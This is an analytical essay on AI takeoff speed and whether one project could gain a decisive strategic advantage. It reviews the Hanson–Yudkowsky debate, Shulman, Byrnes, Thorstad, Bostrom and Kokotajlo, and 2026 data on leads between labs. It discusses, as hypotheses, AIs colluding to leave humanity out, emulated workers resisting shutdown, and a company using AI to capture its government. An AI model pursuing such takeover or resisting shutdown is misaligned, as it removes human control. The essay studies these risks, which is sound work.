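Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how far behind the other contenders may be. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the buildings' cooling equipment in satellite photographs and used the amount of heat it could remove to work out how much power the computers could draw. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.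 This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity they gave for Colossus 2, or about 5.5% of the higher figure from late November.

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world, a Google site in Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026. China's position looks worse when single sites are compared than it does in the national totals, where 72% is only about seven times 10%, and a developer can spread some of its work over several sites. But the gap between the sites may still widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028, less than 4% of the 3.7 million that Epoch AI expects the largest site, Meta's Hyperion, to have by then.

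A longer wait may not be enough for China to catch up in AI hardware. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve its hardware substantially by 2030 but probably not to catch Nvidia, because American export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding. Over the next two years, Huawei's memory shortage is likely to ease while its individual chips fall further behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

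Delay may also concentrate computing power among the American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share was rising. In an illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. They couldn't keep quadrupling for much longer, because there would be few chips left to take over from others and they could grow only as fast as factories made new ones.

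AI below the top level, though, is spreading much as Yudkowsky expected. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A lone hacker can afford that, but not a data centre like the one at Horinger, which cost an estimated $6.4 billion to build and is still far behind the leading ones.

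In 2026 both effects of delay are weaker than they might be, because the leading developers use new hardware almost as soon as it appears. This keeps the overhang small and makes the best models so expensive that few rivals can build them. A discovery that made superintelligence possible on a thousand chips would bring back both effects at once. The discoverer would have a huge overhang, and so would everyone else with a thousand chips, as soon as they learned how it was done.

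## The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate (2008): whether improvements stay with one project

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a long public argument whose central question was how soon rivals learn a discoverer's methods. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts, together with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities.

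Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both expected its impact to be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of this scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". In a local takeoff, one project improves so fast that it leaves all the others behind. In a global takeoff, improvements spread from project to project and the whole world speeds up together.

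A global takeoff can still be very fast. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect a world economy that doubles about once a month, which would make it roughly 4,000 times as large after a year. But a company growing at that rate and one month ahead of its nearest rival would be only twice as large. If no slower doublings came first, this would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, though it would not have to lead to anyone ruling the world.

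### Hanson: many small pieces

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He then said that Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

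Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled through time and seen a modern computer. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a later post he compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a town that suddenly outclasses New York, because a city works well when people have got many details right.

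He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It narrows if competitors buy from one another, use the same standards, or can find out what the others are doing.

Hanson thought that much of history could be explained by how easily improvements leaked to others. The first humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes hardly ever cross between species. Farming and industry spread partly by imitation, so their pioneers gained a much smaller advantage. Britain became very powerful by industrialising first, but not the world's only power.

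We can't tell from these few cases how easily AI improvements will spread from one project to others. A new AI method might spread as the steam engine did, or it might be as useless to other projects as a human gene is to a chimpanzee.

### Yudkowsky: improvements that feed on themselves

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was comparing AI with the wrong things. People invented writing, science and computers, all with the same kind of brain. An AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would be improving the thing that makes the improvements.

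He used the example of a nuclear reactor, where almost the same physics can lead to very different outcomes, to show why this might matter. If each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average, each starting neutron leads to about 1,700 in total before the reaction dies out. If each releases 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,200 generations for as long as the fuel lasts.

Engelbart's tools were below this threshold. They made typing and editing easier, but people still had to do the hard part of invention in their heads. Yudkowsky imagined a 50% boost that leads to a further 10% and then 1%. The total is about 67%, too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. A small project also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, working 50% faster speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

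An AI project could escape these limits if it did most of its own research and the AI did most of the work. But Hanson kept asking why other projects wouldn't soon have the same improvements. Yudkowsky had three main answers:

- AI projects had little in common, so one project's discovery might not fit another's design.
- People can't install a better algorithm in their own brains, however freely its inventors share it.
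- A very fast mind could do a great deal before anything leaked. At 10,000 times human speed, a 50-minute lead is worth nearly a year of thought, and a week's lead is worth about 190 years.

The point about human brains applies even if Hanson is right that improvements would leak between machines. Yudkowsky suggested that several AIs might trade improvements, take off together and reach a compromise among themselves that left humanity out. People would then lose even though the takeoff was global among the machines.

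Yudkowsky also distinguished three kinds of technology. With the first, nobody can get far enough ahead to dominate, even if everyone keeps secrets. With the second, a leader can dominate only if competitors refuse to share. With the third, sharing doesn't help, because somebody eventually makes one more discovery and can take over before passing it on. He thought advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) probably belonged to the second kind, but he argued that AI did not.

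Hanson replied that people can turn any technology into a winner-takes-all contest by expecting their rivals to treat it as one. Yudkowsky needed a separate argument to show that AI was naturally more dangerous than other inventions in this respect. The reactor example shows how much can depend on crossing a threshold, but it doesn't show that a single AI project will cross it first, or that its rivals will still be well below it.

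### Hanson's crowd of emulations

Hanson thought the most likely route to machine intelligence was emulation, also called uploading, which begins with a scan of a particular human brain. In 2008 he guessed that this would take two to six decades.

In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups start trying once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes. When one group succeeds, investors pour money into the race, and Hanson couldn't see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

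The leader then tries to make its emulations cheaper. The first few tenfold savings come easily, but later ones are hard to find. Once an emulation costs well below the wages of some profession, the leader cannot resist selling. Regulators and customers need months or years to adjust, which gives competitors time to catch up. Before long, huge numbers of emulated workers are running on computers with many owners.

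*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that a later move from emulations to AI should be less explosive, because a new AI would face emulations that were already fast and numerous. This is the late-development argument. However, the summary adds that emulations could also extend the lead of whoever developed them first.

### Shulman's reply

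Carl Shulman thought that emulations could themselves cause a local takeoff. In a guest post for Hanson and Yudkowsky, he described a project by three quantities: *s*, the researcher-years it has spent on improving emulations; *h*, its computing hardware; and *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Its knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

More knowledge makes emulations more efficient, so *e* rises with *s*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises only as the square root of *s*, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If *e* rises as the square of *s*, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and knowledge in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

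Hardware matters whichever of these is true. In the model, a thousand times as much hardware makes every step a thousand times as fast, so five years of progress takes less than two days. Shulman pointed out that a project with a few thousand human employees could suddenly expand on this scale, because once an emulation can do their work, the project needs only more computers to add researchers. A government could give it a large share of the country's server farms and immediately have millions of copies at work. The model is too simple to show how quickly they would succeed, since it leaves out experiments that can't be hurried and assumes that a million researchers never duplicate each other's work.

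Hanson objected that owning the researchers gives no special advantage. If an emulation could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, its owner gives up $100 an hour by keeping it in the laboratory, and a competitor with money could hire it for the same price. Shulman answered that this holds only if the leader offers its emulations for hire, since competitors can't get them at any price if the leader keeps them and the design to itself.

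So the outcome depends on whether the leader sells early. Hanson thought the revenue would be too tempting to refuse. Shulman thought a company could make far more by improving its emulations in private first, and he very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave a company in control of it.

Shulman also argued that numbers might favour the leader. A project could scan one loyal expert and make a million copies, all starting with the same aims. The copies could watch one another and restore a saved version if their aims began to drift. He thought this would make cartels possible with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale". Hanson was sceptical because twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and because he expected companies to choose whom to scan mostly by earning power, not loyalty.

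In another post, Shulman asked how Hanson's economy would deal with workers it no longer needed. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language comes into use, copies of another programmer, Bob, do the work more cheaply, and the Alices can't pay for the computers they run on. Their owners switch them off. Shulman argued that if the Alices and others like them resist, the human owners may lose everything, and if they don't resist, emulations are obedient enough for somebody to use them to conquer the world.

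The last step needs more support. Courts today can evict people who don't want to leave, because the police who enforce the order aren't losing their own homes. Thousands of owners might each be able to control their own workers without any of them controlling the rest. A successful rebellion needn't produce a single ruler either, since the rebels could be as divided as the owners were.

The three men made very different assumptions about speed, timing and numbers:

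| | Speed | Timing | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The whole economy grows much faster, but no project gets far ahead | Emulations arrive in two to six decades, and hand-coded AI probably later | Dozens of projects compete, and many owners share the emulations |
| Yudkowsky | One AI takes off within weeks or hours | AI arrives when there is already more hardware than people know how to use well | A better way of thinking beats a larger number of thinkers |
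| Shulman | Emulations improve very rapidly once they can do their own research | Large server farms already exist when the first affordable emulation arrives | The leader can create millions of allies by copying |

Yudkowsky argued that numbers count for little, since one human brain can outthink the evolution of whole species that weigh a million times as much. But evolution can't study its opponent and copy what works, whereas a crowd of slower but intelligent rivals could.

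### What language models did to both pictures

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, came to dominate AI, and they seem to have spread much as Hanson expected. In 2017, Google researchers published the design that nearly all of them use, and other companies built on it. The leading laboratories have since stayed within months of one another, and anyone can download quite capable models. Companies also sell access to their models instead of hiding them until they can take over the world.

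Yudkowsky's claim that AI projects have little in common has held up badly. Language models are similar enough that an improvement to one can be useful in another, though companies now keep many of their methods secret.

Hanson was less accurate about how people would build AI. In 2008 he defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. He called the collection of facts spectacular and thought serious AI projects would want to import it if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky said he feared Cyc no more than he would a dictionary. Language models did need an enormous amount of knowledge, but they learned it from ordinary text with a single general method, and they displaced much hand-built software.

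Hanson also continued to study the case where AI grows out of accumulated tools. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published his proposal to spend three years analysing a multipolar world in which AI develops this way. The proposal treats a breakthrough in the design of minds as a separate possibility.

Hanson's own list of conditions helps explain why both men were partly right. Two of those conditions are how much depends on a few crucial choices and how easily others can copy them. With language models, one general design mattered enormously, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but other projects copied it almost at once. A future design could matter as much and take longer to copy.

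### Byrnes: a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that such a design will probably be found. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover how the human brain learns, and thinks the answer will be fairly simple. His reasons are that the genome is too small to hold a very complicated design, and that the same brain that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets.

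He expects this kind of AI to look unimportant until very late. He thinks that once it can do impressive things that language models can't, it will need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He estimates that this would take two years or less, and thinks it might even happen in a single training run. By comparison, he says the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast based on language models, allows for millions of person-years.

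Byrnes also thinks that the new AI could learn with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. If so, the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra could train it about 47,000 times. The first superintelligence would have an enormous hardware overhang, and it wouldn't need to improve itself to get ahead.

None of the three assumptions behind the selection forecast would then protect rivals. Takeoff would be too fast for them to respond. Byrnes argues that five years of widespread human-level AI beforehand wouldn't help, because a superintelligence equivalent to a million very fast geniuses could outbid or crush all the weaker machines.

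A published reply objects that a worse version of the new AI would probably come first. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters, so it would be useful well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The reply estimates that takeoff would last roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. It also points out that language models took many years of research, even though their core is fairly simple and could be explained in a 30-page guide.

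Byrnes answers that nobody would pay much attention to an early version if it did nothing that language models couldn't already do. This is a good point about timing, because the more capable ordinary AI becomes, the longer a new approach could go unnoticed. But the new approach would also have to become more capable to outperform ordinary AI.

Byrnes's scenario also allows for rivals. If training is so cheap, tens of thousands of groups could do it once they knew the method. He expects a training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks, so a group that learned the method immediately might be only a couple of weeks behind.

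### Thorstad: why growth might slow

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving AI will grow faster and faster until it is many times as intelligent as people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so companies had to put in far more effort to keep up the pace. Yudkowsky answered this kind of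 argument in 2008 and developed his answer further in 2013. He argued that evolution produced the human brain under roughly constant pressure, and that later improvements don't seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones.

Thorstad also argues that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine tenths of the process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, it is only ten times as fast. An AI might rewrite its software in an hour and still have to wait for people to mine materials, build factories and generate power.

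His other evidence is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Whether the gains in chess and Go look linear depends on the scale. Players of both games measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. A lead of 800 points makes the ratio a hundred to one. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

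Thorstad is more convincing about Bostrom's model of an explosion, in which

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom calls the effort that goes into improving the AI "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming instead that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. With his numbers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He based the assumption of falling difficulty on past progress in computing, which he treated as the result of roughly constant effort. But Thorstad's figures show that effort in chip research was growing fast.

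Thorstad says slower growth makes it harder to argue that one AI will rule, because competitors and governments would have more time to respond. But a project may not need to become thousands of times as intelligent as its rivals to subdue them, so it could do so before its growth levels off. Byrnes's argument also withstands most of this criticism, because a new kind of AI would still have easy improvements left to find.

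Diminishing returns help rivals that can copy the leader. The leader has to find each new improvement itself, and each is harder to find than the last, while its rivals can copy the earlier ones with much less work. If they can't find out what the leader has discovered, they have to do the same difficult research and may stay just as far behind.

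## How long a lead must be to decide the outcome

Even if rivals can't copy the leader, a head start may matter very little, depending on how capability grows. A six-month lead made almost no difference in medieval farming, but it could decide the outcome during a takeoff.

If two projects follow the same path a lead L apart and capability doubles every T, the leader is always

2^(L/T)

times as capable as the follower. The earlier example of a six-month lead with monthly doublings gives 64. The same six months makes the leader 1.41 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and only 1.02 times if it doubles every 15 years. The formula also works backwards. A thousandfold advantage takes about ten doublings, so the leader needs to be ten years ahead if each doubling takes a year, but only ten months ahead if each takes a month.

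Growth might also speed up over time. In a simple case, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before a date at which the formula gives infinity. If the leader has M months left, a follower six months behind has M + 6, so the leader is (M + 6)/M times as capable. With five years left, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as the follower. With one month left, it is 7 times as capable, and with one week left, 27 times.

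If growth slows down, the lead loses its value. If two projects improve by the same amount every month, a one-year-old project is twice as capable as a six-month-old one, but nine years later it is only about 5% ahead.

What ratio is enough to dominate the world is a separate question, which participants discussed in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everybody else. Christiano said that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant replied that the team could concentrate on a small but crucial part of the economy, such as the armed forces. Christiano acknowledged that a sudden change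 in what is valuable could raise a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90%.

### Bostrom: the usual gap between projects

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the likely length of takeoff with the gaps in earlier technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik. He concluded that the leader in such a race is typically a few months to a few years ahead.

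If takeoff lasts only days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none may ever be far enough ahead to subdue the others. If it lasts months or years, either could happen. As an invented example, suppose the second project starts its takeoff between zero and three years after the first, with every gap in that range equally likely. The chance that the leader finishes before the second project starts is over 99% for a one-week takeoff, 67% for a one-year takeoff, and zero for one of three years or more.

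But a project can win even if others start before it finishes. According to a blog summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 5* (2020), Bostrom thought the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff was not fast, because growth would probably accelerate after the "crossover". *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, defines the crossover as the point where most of the input to an AI's further growth comes from the AI itself. The first project to reach it would accelerate while its rivals were still progressing at human speed.

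Grace pointed out that before the crossover, by definition, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is then probably improving about as fast as the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo overlooked a version of this point in 2019, and he later withdrew his best-known argument about leads because of it.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Many people expected a slow takeoff to prevent a single winner. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, thought that in the short term it would probably preserve something closer to the existing balance of power. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and still put the chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more. His argument had three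 main steps:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years will be as good as 30 years was then.
3. An AI project could build up a lead of that length.

For the first step, he imagined moving all of Germany from 1939 to 1910, and guessed that it would have about a 90% chance of defeating everybody else. He also pointed out that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He admitted he was no historian. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes only 2.4 times as large in 30 years, so his examples depend on new weapons making old ones useless.

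The second step follows from the first formula if the ratio needed for conquest stays the same. If each doubling takes a tenth as long, any given number of doublings also takes a tenth as long.

One objection to the third step is that nobody can pull ahead of the world without innovating faster than the whole world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the leader needs only more secrets than any other single project. He doubted that spying would become 10 to 100 times as fast, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought a leader could put off selling its discoveries, since DeepMind had never made a profit and its parent company kept funding it.

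In the future Kokotajlo described, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves. One of them starts a year ahead, but leaks later cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo compared that to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers of 10 to 100 give only 5 to 50 years, so six months would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

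### The mistake

Kokotajlo noticed a bigger problem a few months later. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he restated the argument more carefully and explained why it failed.

In the improved version, a project needs a lead of 0.3 to 3 years at the start of takeoff and must keep it for a few years. Such leads are fairly common in technology, so the main uncertainty is whether a lead would last. Spies, leaks and lost sales could shorten it. But a leader has sole use of its secrets, can lobby for regulations that hold back competitors, and finds it easier to attract talent and investment. Kokotajlo had judged that leads were, if anything, more likely to grow than to shrink.

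He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the rival lacks, the rival is three years behind. If everyone starts to work ten times as fast, the rival can make up those 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old speed. Faster progress shortens the lead needed for conquest and the leader's actual lead by the same proportion.

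Kokotajlo compared competing projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate in the same way. If each project makes all its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

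To continue the example, suppose 900 public ideas now appear each year, the leader adds 100 secret ones, and the rival finds none on its own. After three years the leader has 600 secrets, twice as many as before, but its lead has fallen from three years to eight months.

A speed-up sharply raises the ratio 2^(L/T) if the leader's progress comes from its own work, because L stays the same while T shrinks. If the progress comes mostly from public research, L and T shrink together and the ratio barely changes. This is a measurable form of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Openness adds to the progress that all projects share. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examines several kinds of openness, including open source code, science and data.

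### Kokotajlo's revised view

Kokotajlo said his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that faster progress would shorten the lead needed for domination and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He gave no calculation for the 30%, but the example above can be used to check it. The leader needs 3,000 secrets and starts with 300. If progress is ten times as fast as before, the world finds 1,000 ideas a year, and a company that finds 30% of them and leaks none needs nine years. If progress is a hundred times as fast, the company needs about 11 months. His figure is therefore plausible near the top of Christiano's range but not near the bottom.

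One reader suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. He said only that a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company might use AI to help it take over its government through lobbying and activism rather than by force. In Grace's reading group, he made a similar point about the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred Spaniards had many local allies but still ended up in charge. If that could happen again, the ratio needed for domination may be much lower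 than a comparison of budgets suggests.

Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, has since argued for slowing the race. Lawfare interviewed him about "AI 2040", a plan in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a verified slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

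A slowdown of this kind reduces the advantage that a lead of a given length provides. Suppose ten doublings in capability separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If they take one year, a project six months ahead is 32 times as capable as its rival. If they take ten years, it is only 1.4 times as capable. But the slowdown has to begin before the gap opens, because a project that was already five doublings ahead when it began would be five years ahead of its rival.

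### How short each round can get

The most extreme leads come from growth of the 1/(time remaining) kind, and it's not obvious that AI could grow like that. Economists often write

rate of change of A = k · A^r

where A is the AI's capability and k is a constant. Like Shulman's model, this can reach infinity at a definite date. It does so whenever r is greater than 1, and r = 2 gives exactly 1/(time remaining).

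*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such models reach infinity too easily because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test its successor, and the successor can't help until it exists. The paper calls the time each round takes the generation time.

If every round of improvement takes at least a day, no more than 365 rounds fit into a year. Capability may become enormous, but it stays finite however much each round adds. It can become infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on would fit, because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on would not, because their sum eventually exceeds any limit. The size of each improvement matters much less, because adding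 the same small amount each time is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described AI researchers that take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. At this rate their speed would become infinite after four years, but the limits of real chip factories would stop the doubling long before then.

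The paper predicts that every kind of improvement will have some minimum generation time. Replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. Better methods for a model's main training run take months. An AI can change the software wrapped around a model in seconds, but these changes soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same. Growth would therefore speed up as AI took over the work from people, settle into a very fast but steady exponential, and finally level off.

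A lead of the same length would matter more at some stages of development than at others. Suppose each round of improvement makes an AI 20% more capable. When a round takes six months, a six-month lead is one round, and the leader is 1.2 times as capable as the follower. When a round takes a week, the same lead is 26 rounds, which makes the leader about 114 times as capable. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, the ratio stops growing. If both projects then approach the same ceiling, the ratio falls back towards 1, and the follower arrives six months after the leader. A lead might therefore be decisive only for a limited period, and a cautious leader could let that period pass. However, the paper notes that different projects might level off at different levels of capability, in which case the follower might never catch up.

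A lead can also become more valuable without capability ever reaching infinity. If an AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, a one-month lead puts its holder 10% ahead, then 20%, then 30%. The paper shows that capability would never reach infinity if this pattern continued, but after a year the one-month lead would make its holder more than twice as capable as the follower.

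### Measured leads in 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, five points is a lead of about four months.

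The figure is rough because the June leader's score on the index has a margin of error of about three points. If the November scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the lead could be anything from less than a month to about eight months. The lead also didn't last long. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record from OpenAI and held it for 23 days.

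We would expect this from rivals whose leads are shorter than a generation. If two companies each release a new model once a year, six months apart, each is ahead for half the year.

Developers that usually let anyone download their models are further behind. Epoch AI's scores and release dates show how long each of these models took to match one that had already been at the frontier:

| Model | Release | Score | First model to score at least as high | Lag |
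|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 months |

All five come from China, but companies elsewhere lag too. By the same measure, the models that xAI and Meta released in August 2026 were about six months behind, although both companies have had some of the largest data centres in the world.

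The four-month lead and the six-month lag both fall within the range Bostrom expected. They also fall within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but he was assuming a much faster takeoff. If capability doubled once a year, a four-month lead would make the leader only 1.26 times as capable. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on the AI 2027 forecast, considers what China might do if the United States were going to reach superintelligence three months earlier. For a three-month lead to make the leader a thousand times as capable, capability would have to double about every nine days.

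We can't tell from the index how close we are to that. Steady progress in points may be exponential on another scale, as with Elo ratings in chess. Time is a safer measure of the lead, but converting points into time requires knowing the current pace.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The pace may be increasing. The best score was about 162.5 in June 2026 and reached 174 by November, a rate of about 27 points a year, nearly double the earlier trend. Epoch AI's trend line had projected about 168 for the week of the new record, with a 90% chance that the next leading model would score between roughly 164 and 174, so the record was at the very top of the expected range. One surprising score doesn't prove that the trend has changed, but if the faster pace is real, a five-point lead equals about two months instead of four, which is the shrinkage that Kokotajlo had overlooked.

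AI's growing role in its own development could explain the faster pace, but Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of that role. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually good result of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

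The accounts may be compatible. The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and enhance its successors. AI could do much of this work without greatly raising the overall pace, because of the slow steps Thorstad described. If the 12% of code changes that needed no human help had once taken 12% of the staff's time, automating them would make the staff only about 14% faster. AI's help with the other 88% could add much more. The pace may also have risen between the two statements.

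Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was clearer about the pace. He wrote in September that progress had sped up noticeably since the summer and that AI's growing role in AI research was an important reason, according to *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). He was arguing for a slowdown at the time, so a faster pace supported his case, but a company that wanted to reassure regulators would have a motive to report a slower one. Only measurements from inside the laboratories could show whether he was right.

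The size of a lead also depends on who can use the AI that does the research. If a company sells access to its best model, the model speeds up its competitors too and becomes part of Kokotajlo's wind. If the company keeps the model to itself, only its own research speeds up, and its lead might then stay the same number of months while each month brought more progress.

### What public releases conceal

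The measured leads compare models that outsiders can test, but the leading laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic didn't release it publicly. Even Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic did release, was hard to score. When its safeguards flagged a request, most testers got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or handle by passing the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index, so Fable 5's score partly reflected the older model's performance.

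Release dates can mislead too. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and tests it for six months, while a competitor finishes an equally good one in June and releases it after a month. Both models appear in July, so the companies look tied, but the first has been five months ahead and may have used the time to build its next model. Release dates can also make a lead look larger than it is. When Fable 5.2 set its record, GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly ready, since no company trains a leading model from scratch in eight days.

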